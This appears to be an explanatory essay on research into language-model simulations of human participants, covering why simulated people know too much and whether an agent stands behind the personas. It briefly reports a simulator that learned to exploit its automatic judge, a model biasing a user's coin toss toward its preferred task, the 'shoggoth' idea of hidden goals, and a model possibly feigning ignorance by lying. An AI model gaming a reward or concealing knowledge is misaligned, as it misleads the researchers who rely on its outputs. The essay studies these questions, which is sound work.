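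The trip-planning dialogues come closer to excess knowledge, because each simulated traveller's prompt contained a private list of preferences. In one dialogue the other speaker opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The real person and the base model's traveller only said they were fine. The post-trained model's traveller went on to ask for Covid-friendly places with outdoor seating. Another model was used to count the preferences travellers expressed. The counts per utterance were 2.8 to 6.6 for post-trained models, 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. Kang and colleagues note that post-trained models tended to repeat the list's wording, which inflated those models' counts. Even so, the travellers gave away information from the prompt much as Raphael did when he explained his own misconception.

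Kang and colleagues acknowledge that both base and post-trained models struggle to "unknow" what they know when given a persona. They say base models reproduce many of the false beliefs and faulty methods typical of people, but usually less often than people do. They give no figures, but the sum over documents predicts this pattern.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) lists five challenges for simulation, which are diversity, bias, sycophancy, alienness and generalisation. Kang and colleagues start from this list and attribute the first four to post-training. They treat the problem of unknowing separately, as one that base models share.

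### What rewards do to a crowd

Post-training favours answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes the training data as curated for helpful, polished and structured responses. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) use a standard formula for the outcome of one common form of this training:

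new probability of x ∝ base probability of x × exp(r(x)/β),

where r(x) is the reward for answer x and β limits how far training can move the model from its starting point.

Suppose that a base model's crowd is right 30% of the time, exactly like real people, and that the reward factor, exp(r/β), is ten times larger for the correct answer than for any wrong one. The share of correct answers becomes

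(0.30 × 10) / (0.30 × 10 + 0.70) = 0.81.

The two causes can therefore produce almost the same crowd. The perfect predictor with 80% of its weight on texts that print the answer was right 86% of the time without any reward. With 95% of its weight on real records, it was right 33.5% of the time, and the same tenfold reward would raise that to 83%. The cause couldn't be identified from the wrong answers either. If they all earn the same reward, their relative proportions stay the same, so the crowd makes the same mistakes less often.

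The formula describes training in which the model answers as itself. It doesn't show whether the habit of answering correctly carries over when the prompt asks what a simulated participant, such as Ms. Huang, said. To find out, researchers need to compare how well a base model and its post-trained version predict what people actually did.

### Predicting what people did

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychological experiments. It contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. For each response, the researchers measured the probability a model gave to what the person did.

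Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. On average, instruction tuning made predictions worse by 0.11 standard deviations, and training in step-by-step reasoning made them worse by 0.14. Both effects are below 0.2, the conventional benchmark for a small effect. But the effect of instruction tuning has grown in the Qwen family, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models got better at predicting people.

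The gap was largest for experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's mental shortcuts and that reasoning training then replaces these with correct answers. They did not test this directly, but they did test a simpler explanation, that post-training only makes a model more certain. If that were true, the model's most likely answer would match people's responses as often as before. It matched them less often, so post-training must also change which answer is most likely.

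Shapira and colleagues found that post-training can help as well as hurt. They used 120 pairs of models to predict 10,050 decisions by people in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. When both models received identical prompts, the base model still did better about five times as often as the other model. Telling the models to predict what a human would do, or to play a naive player, made almost no difference.

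Post-trained models did better than base models when there was no history to react to. They won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round of bargaining, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. Post-trained models also did better on games played only once (57 to 14) and on choices between lotteries (62 to 28). In the one-off games, their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. People's choices were also fairly close to it (correlation 0.62). Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves predictions towards how people ought to act. This makes predictions more accurate when people act that way, and less accurate when they bluff, retaliate or respond to how the other player has treated them.

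The lottery result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models predict people will choose between gambles more rationally than they do. Part of the explanation may be that a correlation doesn't penalise predictions for being too extreme, as Llama-3-70B's were when it reasoned in writing. A post-trained model can therefore be better at ranking lotteries by popularity and still simulate a crowd that is nearly unanimous about each one. The measure Binz and colleagues used does penalise this overconfidence.

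Other comparisons favour base models or purpose-built ones. Kang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Lyman and colleagues as evidence that base models are more faithful to human behaviour in social science. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting an assistant to play a user works poorly. Kang and colleagues summarise that paper's position as "better assistants yield worse simulators".

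Together these studies make a good case that post-training usually moves a model away from how people behave. They are weaker evidence about excess knowledge, because none reports how often a base model and its post-trained version correctly answer factual questions that most people get wrong. The closest evidence is that davinci, a base model, apparently gave the exact speed of light for at least a quarter of its simulated people. A reasonable reading is that pretraining supplies some of the excess, and post-training adds to it and removes much of the variety.

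Whether post-training helps or hurts probably depends on what it rewards. The proprietary models that kept hidden facts out of their characters' replies were all post-trained, so post-training doesn't always make characters know too much.

### One model proposes and another selects

If base models vary more like people but sometimes wander off the subject, a researcher could combine them with post-trained models. In what Kang and colleagues call a tandem model, a base model writes several candidate replies, and a post-trained model chooses the one that best fits the conversation. The post-trained model has to copy its choice word for word, so it can't rewrite the reply in an assistant's style.

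On Reddit, Mistral-24B's base model wrote candidate replies and the post-trained Qwen3-14B selected among them. This combination had a MAUVE score of 0.93, compared with 0.97 for the base model alone and 0.78 for Qwen3-14B alone. Its eight replies to each conversation amounted to about 5.4 distinct ones, compared with 6.2 for the base model and 3.3 for Qwen3-14B. When Qwen3-14B also wrote the candidates, MAUVE fell to 0.73 and the number of distinct replies to 3.1, so the variety must have come from the base model.

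Selection helped most with the order of moves in a conversation, such as making a request and then giving details. Over three-turn sequences in the booking dialogues, the tandem model's Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) from people was 0.280, versus 0.330 for the base model alone. But the choice of base model mattered a good deal. With candidates from Qwen3-14B's base model, selection lowered MAUVE on the same dialogues from 0.71 to 0.40.

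This kind of tandem model doesn't limit what a simulated person knows. If most of the base model's candidates are correct, the post-trained model will probably choose a correct one. Kang and colleagues are exploring a version in which the post-trained model estimates the probability that someone with the person's background would know a fact, then accepts, with that probability, a reply that uses the fact. If it rejects the reply, the base model answers again without the fact.

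This addresses the first of the two quantities, but the acceptance rule can leave too few correct answers. Suppose that 30% of people know an answer and the base model gives it 86% of the time. Accepting 30% of those replies leaves 0.86 × 0.30 = 25.8% correct instead of 30%, because the base model's errors have already removed some. Deciding once for each simulated person whether they know the fact would avoid this. The scheme also depends on good estimates, and when models estimated how many people would choose each gamble, they assumed people were more rational than they are. Kang and colleagues report no results for this version.

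### Training on what people answered

Researchers can also train a model further on people's actual responses. This raises the weight of real records in the sum over documents for prompts that resemble those records. If that weight reached 100%, the invented crowd would be right 30% of the time, like the people it imitates. The records also contain people's actual wrong answers, so they can correct both quantities.

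*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model of that name, trained on responses from psychological experiments. In the Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments outside its training set. It predicted people's responses better, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.48, but the estimate is more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning. Further training can therefore make a model more like people, even on new tasks.

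The test has limits. Binz led both the work on Centaur and the study that evaluated it. The new tasks were also psychological experiments, so the result doesn't show how Centaur would do on a school reading test or a general-knowledge quiz. An average improvement in predicting responses also doesn't show whether simulated people of a given age or education know the right amount.

Training on narrower data, as with the simulated partisans and StudentSim, has shown similar promise and similar limits.

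Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b on the user's side of real conversations with assistants. Assistants performed worse with UserLM-8b as the user than with an assistant model prompted to play the user. Naous and colleagues attribute this to UserLM-8b's more realistic conversations. If they are right, developers who test an assistant with prompted models will overestimate how well it handles real users.

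The goal of post-training also matters. Kang and colleagues cite 2026 research in which a simulator trained to score well with an automatic judge learned to exploit the judge's preferences, and then assigned lower probability to what people had actually said. Training that directly raises the probability of people's own words avoids this particular failure.

### What a fuller description adds

A researcher who can't train a model can still describe the person in more detail. Binz and colleagues tested this by putting an interview before each transcript, covering the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire responses where these were available. The effect on predictions of individual responses was negligible, between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. It was no larger in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter. This may be because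 each transcript covers a whole session, so the person's earlier responses already reveal more than their age would.

Descriptions of how people behave may be more useful for simulating them than biographical ones. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built descriptions from records of how people had played three kinds of game. In the public-goods games, players decide how much money to put into a shared account that benefits the group. In the bargaining games, three players trade chips whose values are private. In the money-request games, two players each ask for an amount and earn a bonus if it relates to the other's request in a particular way, such as being exactly one less.

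A language model scored each participant from 0 to 10 on features from earlier research, such as how sharply they cut their contributions after others behaved badly. Another model then simulated players from these profiles. The researchers tried the features singly and in combination on one set of experiments, then tested the best choices on new participants playing under different rules. In the table, a score of 0 means the simulation did no better than a simple uninformed baseline, and 100 means it matched people as well as a second human sample would.

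| Description in the prompt | Public goods | Bargaining | Money request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best general-purpose persona | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| One selected feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Two selected features | 59.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| All available features | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

One well-chosen feature worked better than no description or any general-purpose persona. Adding more features gave no clear benefit, and in bargaining the full profile was clearly worse than the single feature.

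Two of the features that came second in the selection describe competence: how accurately a participant had applied the rules in the public-goods games, and whether their choice fitted the instructions in the money-request games. Both improved the simulations during selection, but neither clearly helped under new rules. This is some evidence that stating how well a person understands a task doesn't reliably give a simulated person the same level of understanding.

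The scores also describe whole populations. In the money-request games, the selected feature improved the overall mix of requests, but the simulation without a profile did better when Na and colleagues compared each simulated request with what people chose under the same payoff rules. Profiles also transferred badly between some kinds of game. A feature chosen for the money-request games lowered the public-goods score to −68.0, far below the score with no description.

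## An agent behind the persona, or a predictor given too little to go on

No kind of description has so far reliably given simulated people the right amount of knowledge. This could be because the descriptions contain too little information, as in the predictor account, or because of the agent playing the part, as in the underlying-agent account. The two accounts have more in common than their names suggest.

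### Authors, simulators and role play

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model can learn about writers from their text alone. His demonstration uses a toy encyclopaedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both, even where they conflict. Each article lists ten statements its author believes, without naming the author's type.

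Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and had it write new ones. Of the new articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only an O-type author, close to the equal thirds in the training text. At the fifth token, a probe could read the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. If each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, one O-type author in 16 will by chance have drawn all five statements from the same set, so 98% is about the highest accuracy possible. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network wrote A-type text 89% of the time.

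The network as a whole has no consistent beliefs, since its articles contradict one another. But within an article, it keeps to one author once the text shows which one is writing. A prompt that says only "Ms. Huang" is like the start of an article that any of the three authors could have written.

Andreas also gives an example from text-davinci-002, the model behind LM-5's crowds. A character called Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When Pat is described as a physicist, Pat predicts that they will fall at the same rate. When Pat is described as never having seen the demonstration, Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and the narration corrects this and explains why. Changing a few words changed what Pat knew, and the correction shows that the model could give the right answer in the same passage as the wrong one. These are single samples chosen as illustrations,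 so they don't show how often this works.

Also in 2022, a writer known as janus published the essay *Simulators*. As the blog Astral Codex Ten summarises it, janus argued that a model like GPT is a simulator, not an agent pursuing a goal, a genie carrying out orders or an oracle answering questions. In this view, the characters it produces are simulacra.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, but a model that hasn't written down a choice hasn't made one. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the reveal, it may name a different object. Ms. Huang's education is likewise undetermined until the text specifies it.

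A character could, however, be somewhat more settled than the transcript shows. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that a model also carries forward internal information about every earlier token. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction that follows 100 tokens draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and that "it is role-play all the way down". On their view, a user who talks a chatbot into making threats has found another character in its repertoire, not the model's true self. But their argument is about base models, so it leaves open whether post-training could add a character that stays the same across personas.

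### A predictor has to know more than the people it predicts

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that models learn to predict human errors, which is different from learning to make them. An actor who could foresee your mistakes could play you, mistakes included, without being as error-prone as you are.

Predicting a text can also take more ability than writing it. Someone can easily produce a list of large numbers with their prime factors by multiplying pairs of primes. A model that reads each product first has to work out the factors, which is much harder. Yudkowsky claims only that the training task rewards more ability than the writers needed, not that GPT models can factor the products of large primes.

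The same holds for knowledge. Suppose that 1,000 writers each know 10 facts out of 100, chosen at random. Together they almost certainly know all 100, so a model that predicts all the writers well has to know all 100 too. When it writes as one of them, it should still use only that writer's 10. An agent who could play all 1,000 writers would also need all 100 facts. Under both accounts, then, the model should know more than Ms. Huang does. The accounts differ only in their explanation of why that knowledge gets into her answers.

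*R2A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026), a study of how personas affect task performance, distinguishes two ways a persona can go wrong. The model may select an unsuitable persona, or it may select the right one and portray it badly. A model that takes Ms. Huang for a chemist has selected the wrong persona, while one that takes her for an average person but then has her say 660 has portrayed the right persona badly. These errors come mostly from selection on the predictor account and mostly from portrayal on the underlying-agent account.

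One reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay objects that it moves from the training task to the trained model without an argument, since a model trained to predict text might become something other than a predictor. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that emphasizing next-token prediction confuses levels of description. At one level people are predictors too, since their brains predict their next sensory input, yet they still have characters of their own. Knowing how a model was trained therefore isn't enough to choose between the accounts, and the evidence has to come from how it behaves.

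### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training then refines one of them, called the Assistant. Chatbot users mainly talk to this character, which is a persona like the others except that the model returns to it by default.

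One piece of evidence for the predictor account is that training on a narrow habit can change a whole character. Models trained to use archaic names for birds have gone on to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that a person who uses such names probably lived in the nineteenth century, so the training made the Assistant a character from that time.

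Marks and colleagues are unsure whether anything stands behind the Assistant. On the operating-system view, the model is a neutral engine and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. On the shoggoth view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the model has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate view is that the model learns a router in post-training, a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use and may serve a purpose that none of the personas has.

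Other views put something human-like in between. Another persona may be playing the Assistant, either faithfully or in a way that serves its own ends, as an actor playing Hamlet might have him call for higher pay for actors. Or the model may be simulating a whole story with an implied author, so the Assistant's behavior depends partly on where the plot is going.

These views are mainly about agency, by which Marks and colleagues roughly mean having preferences about the future and acting on them. A simulated crowd that gives the exact melting point of aluminium is weak evidence of agency, because knowing a number requires no preferences. A preference that appears where no character should have it would be stronger evidence, and Marks and colleagues report one such case.

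In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a message in which a user offered it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads led to a probability problem, which the model likes, and tails to writing a program for poisoning a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. The text stopped just before the user said how the coin had landed. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias persisted over 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped. The base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

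The missing word was the user's, and the user had no reason to share the Assistant's taste in tasks. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has acquired that preference. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters, which Marks and colleagues call persona leakage. On the story view, the model has learned to predict events that favor the Assistant. Any of these mechanisms could also make Ms. Huang as accurate as the Assistant.

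In other settings, the post-trained models behave much like base models. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting. Instead of writing a poem, it continued the text as though it were part of a data file. They count this against strong versions of the shoggoth view, since a model with goals of its own should show signs of them outside chats too.

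### What each account predicts

The table sets out six questions on which the predictor and underlying-agent accounts lead to different expectations.

| Question | If the model only predicts text | If one agent plays the personas |
|---|---|---|
| Does the excess shrink as the description gets fuller? | Yes, and a complete description removes it | Partly, but some remains however full the description is |
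| Do base models show it? | Yes | Less, if the agent took shape in post-training |
| Does a model leave the same signature on every persona? | No, because the persona determines the text | Yes |
| Does incidental formatting matter? | Yes, because formatting is a clue to the kind of text | Hardly |
| Do stated and used knowledge come apart? | Yes, because each question begins a different text | Only when the agent slips |
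| What do the mistakes look like? | Like the mistakes of the people described | Like attempts to avoid the right answer |

Few of these predictions are strict. A skilful agent could leave out the right facts and so look like a good predictor, and a poor predictor may fail to use even a full description. The prediction about base models also depends on when the agent is supposed to have formed. Marks and colleagues mention an extreme view on which even a base model is an agent with its own purposes. On that view, excess knowledge or reasoning ability in base models would not be evidence for the predictor account.

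Beckmann and Butlin describe a criterion that makes the question about signatures more exact. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough. An agent would stand behind the personas only if one set of beliefs and habits, attributed to the model, predicted what they all do. Philosophers who have applied this kind of test tend to reject the whole model as a candidate because its behaviour varies so much between contexts. But they were looking for coherent beliefs and desires, and a model could lack those and still have fixed habits.

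### Five models and 43 personas

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, measured how much of a simulated person's writing comes from the persona and how much from the model. They ran a simulated social network in which two, three or four models shared 20, 30 or 40 accounts equally. The five models were Qwen3-32B, Magistral-Small, gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4-32B and Gemma-4-31B. They call these "base models", but all five are post-trained.

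The personas came from Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. Each persona prompt contained an agent's display name, short biography and up to five earlier posts. Each account kept the same model throughout a run, and the researchers rotated the assignments between runs so that different models wrote for the same persona. The 214 runs produced 145,090 posts and comments.

Roytburg and Ippolito then trained classifiers to identify the model or the persona behind a text from its words, word pairs and short strings of letters.

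| What the classifier had to identify | Number of options | Accuracy | Accuracy by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 5 | 92% | 20% |
| The model, with personas it had not seen in training | 5 | 90% | 20% |
| The persona | 43 | 32.6% | 2.3% |

The classifier recognised the models easily, with accuracy ranging from 85% for GLM-4 to 98% for gpt-oss and Gemma. It also picked the right persona from 43 at 14 times the chance rate, compared with less than five times the chance rate for picking the right model from five. When Roytburg and Ippolito tested each model separately, the persona result ranged from 9 times the chance rate for Qwen to 22 times for Gemma.

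Another of their comparisons doesn't depend on the number of options in this way. They averaged the texts that each model had written for each persona, then found the closest match to each average among the others. In 92% of cases, the closest match came from the same model writing as a different persona. If every model wrote for every persona, a random match would come from the same model about 20% of the time. So these accounts usually resembled others run by the same model more than the same persona run by another model.

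Some of the signature was phrasing. GLM-4's most distinctive phrases included "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply". But gpt-oss's included "merkle root", a term from cryptography, and "audit trail", so part of its signature was subject matter it brought to its personas.

The model writing for a persona also affected how other accounts responded. The same persona received 11.5 comments per post when gpt-oss wrote for it and 8.9 when Magistral did, with all other assignments unchanged. In networks of two models, the model explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post and the persona 8.6%. In networks of four, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%. Knowing the model added almost nothing once the researchers took the content of the posts into account, so the other accounts were responding to what each model wrote.

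The underlying-agent account requires a habit that stays the same as the personas change, but the study doesn't show where this one comes from. It could come from an Assistant whose phrasing leaks into every part it plays, or from a predictor that post-training pushed towards certain words. Comparing the five models with versions that had no post-training could show whether the habit appeared before or during post-training.

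The classifiers also measured wording, not knowledge, so a persona that writes like gpt-oss doesn't necessarily know everything gpt-oss knows. Because the personas were AI agents, the models may have changed their usual style less than they would when writing as a ten-year-old.

### Sorting the results

The next table assigns results to the account they fit better.

| Question | Result | Fits |
|---|---|---|
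| Fuller description | Stating the pupil's level removed about three quarters of Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's excess on the reading test | Both |
| Fuller description | The same statement barely changed Llama-3.3-70B's scores | Agent |
| Fuller description | Digital twins tended to show perfect knowledge, despite a record of their originals' mistakes | Agent |
| Base models | The base model davinci apparently gave the exact speed of light for about a quarter of its participants | Predictor |
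| Base models | Post-trained models usually predicted people's responses worse than their base models did | Agent |
| Signature | Wording identified the model, whatever the persona | Agent |
| Signature | Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred its own side of a user's coin toss, and its base model did not | Agent |
| Formatting | A new layout raised Gemma-4-31B's use of unheard speech from 0 to 62 points | Predictor |
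| Formatting | Changing the whole prompt format left four proprietary models at 1 point or below | Both |
| Stated and used knowledge | Characters repeated foreign speech that the model said they could not understand | Both |
| Stated and used knowledge | GPT-4o's characters declined far more questions once the model had said that they didn't know the person | Both |
| Mistakes | Part of LM-5's crowd seemed to give the length of Earth's year for Mars | Predictor |
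| Mistakes | Digital twins showed a default effect in a famous experiment but not in a new one | Predictor |
| Mistakes | GPT-4o's characters chose the right answer less often than guessing would | Agent |

The persona selection model explains the three results on post-training and signatures marked "Agent" as well as the underlying-agent account does. These results show that post-training gives a model something that persists across personas, and a default Assistant would persist in the same way.

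The two results marked "Agent" that involve fuller descriptions are weaker evidence. Llama-3.3-70B may be poor at using a stated success rate, and the digital twins' prompts may have been too long for the model to use well. In both cases the prompt contained the information, but the information may not have narrowed the model's predictions.

Both accounts can explain the results on stated and used knowledge. For a predictor, a question about whether a character understands Spanish begins a quiz about the scene, while a cue for the character's next line continues the scene itself. A correct answer in the quiz doesn't constrain the scene unless both are in the same context. An agent may know that the character lacks a fact and still let it slip, as adults did when they predicted where Vicki would look for her violin. Similarly, GPT-4o's answer to the question about the character's knowledge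 could have been text for a predictor to stay consistent with, or a reminder to an agent.

The effect of formatting differed between models. Gemma-4-31B seems to have used the layout as a clue to how much the character could say, which favours the predictor account. The proprietary models followed the rule in every layout, which fits both a careful agent and a predictor that had learned from many examples that characters don't repeat what they can't hear.

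Models trained only on text from a past period could make the test of base models cleaner. A model trained on nothing written after 1875, with no post-training, would have no modern Assistant to leak into the people it simulates. If it simulated a farm labourer who recited a medical treatise, the cause could only be text prediction or an agent that had formed in pretraining.

### Mistakes that avoid the right answer

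Clinicians who suspect that a patient is faking memory loss sometimes use a test with two options per question. A patient who remembers nothing should get about half the answers right by guessing, so a score well below half suggests that the patient knows the answers and is avoiding them. The same reasoning applies to simulated people, because real ignorance rarely produces a score that low.

GPT-4o's characters scored below chance in the CHARM benchmark, with 60 right answers when guessing would have given about 140. Llama-3.1-8B's historical characters also scored below chance on the dates of artworks.

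Both results could come from the model avoiding the truth, or from it choosing wrong answers because they suited the character. To tell these apart, a researcher could offer several wrong answers that suit the character equally well. A model that was avoiding the truth would still score below chance, with its wrong answers spread over the other options, while a model that was choosing answers to suit the character would no longer favour one wrong option over the others.

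Marks and colleagues give another example that bears on feigned ignorance. Suppose a model can simulate one persona who knows about events up to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers then train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate a better-informed persona who lies, or it might switch to the 2020 persona whenever the Olympics come up. Its answers about the Olympics could be identical either way, but the 2020 persona would not be lying.

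Further questions could tell the two apart. A liar hiding knowledge of the Olympics would still know who won the 2022 World Cup, while the persona from 2020 wouldn't know about either. Gaps in real people's knowledge generally cluster like this. Someone who doesn't know the melting point of aluminium, for example, probably doesn't know gold's either. Researchers could check whether a simulated person's gaps cluster in the same way, or whether the model seems to decide separately on each question that the person should get it wrong.

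A more direct test would be to train a probe to read the correct answer from a model's internal state while it answers as itself, then apply the probe while the model plays someone who gets the question wrong. If the probe still found the correct answer, the model would in some sense be holding it back. But this alone would not show that an agent was pretending, because a model writing a story needs the truth as well as the character's mistake, as the narrator's correction in the example of Pat shows.

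Intervening on the model's internal state would give stronger evidence. If a model scores below chance because it avoids the right answer, removing the information about the right answer should raise its score to about chance, since it could no longer identify the answer to avoid. If it has learned the mistakes that people like the persona make, those mistakes should remain.

The closest evidence from the earlier studies comes from Bai and colleagues, who found that a probe for the dates of presidential terms became less accurate when a model played a historical character. If the model had kept an unchanged record of the dates behind the character, the probe should have stayed about as accurate. But the probe still put the terms in nearly the right order, and the date of a presidential term is only one kind of fact. The characters would also have known some of the answers, because many of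 the questions were about presidents from their own lifetimes.

### A default Assistant, or an author who writes everyone

Beckmann and Butlin describe a change in how researchers think about personas. Researchers used to picture a model that was nothing like a person and that produced short-lived characters. More recently, they have given more weight to the persona that post-training shapes, whose behaviour the model predicts by default. A simulated participant such as Ms. Huang would then be a character played by the Assistant, which is itself a character.

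This view explains why so many of the distortions look like helpfulness. The simulated people give exact answers, the pupils accept a teacher's hint and correct themselves, and GPT-3.5's players cooperate and give away more than people do. These are traits of a considerate, well-informed assistant, and an alien agent with its own goals would have no obvious reason to share them. Marks and colleagues also cite research that found a direction in models' internal states that represents being an assistant, with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful, professional human characters. The base models have this direction too, so post-training seems to have selected a kind of character the model could already represent.

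A default Assistant doesn't fully explain why simulated participants know too much. Base models have no such default, yet Kang and colleagues report that they still show fewer of people's false beliefs than people do. Some post-trained models also kept hidden facts almost completely out of their characters' replies, so a default Assistant can evidently play someone who knows less.

The other middle position is that a single implied author writes all the characters. This author knows the whole scene. That would explain why a character can report a foreign conversation, and why Zhang's models used hidden facts nearly as often when they wrote as the author as when they played the character. It would also explain Alice's correct division, since an adult writing about a clever child might well work out the answer.

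An author of this kind need not be an agent behind the personas. Like any persona, the author is inferred from the text, and Andreas's network changes authors from one article to the next. A different prompt could therefore lead the model to infer a different author, perhaps one who knows less. If an all-knowing narrator causes the excess, presenting the scene as a diary should reduce it, because a diarist knows only what they have seen or heard. If the Assistant causes it, removing the chat formatting should reduce it more. A researcher could test each change separately and then both together, using the same characters and model. If the excess persisted in every version, that would be stronger evidence for a fixed agent than any result in the table.
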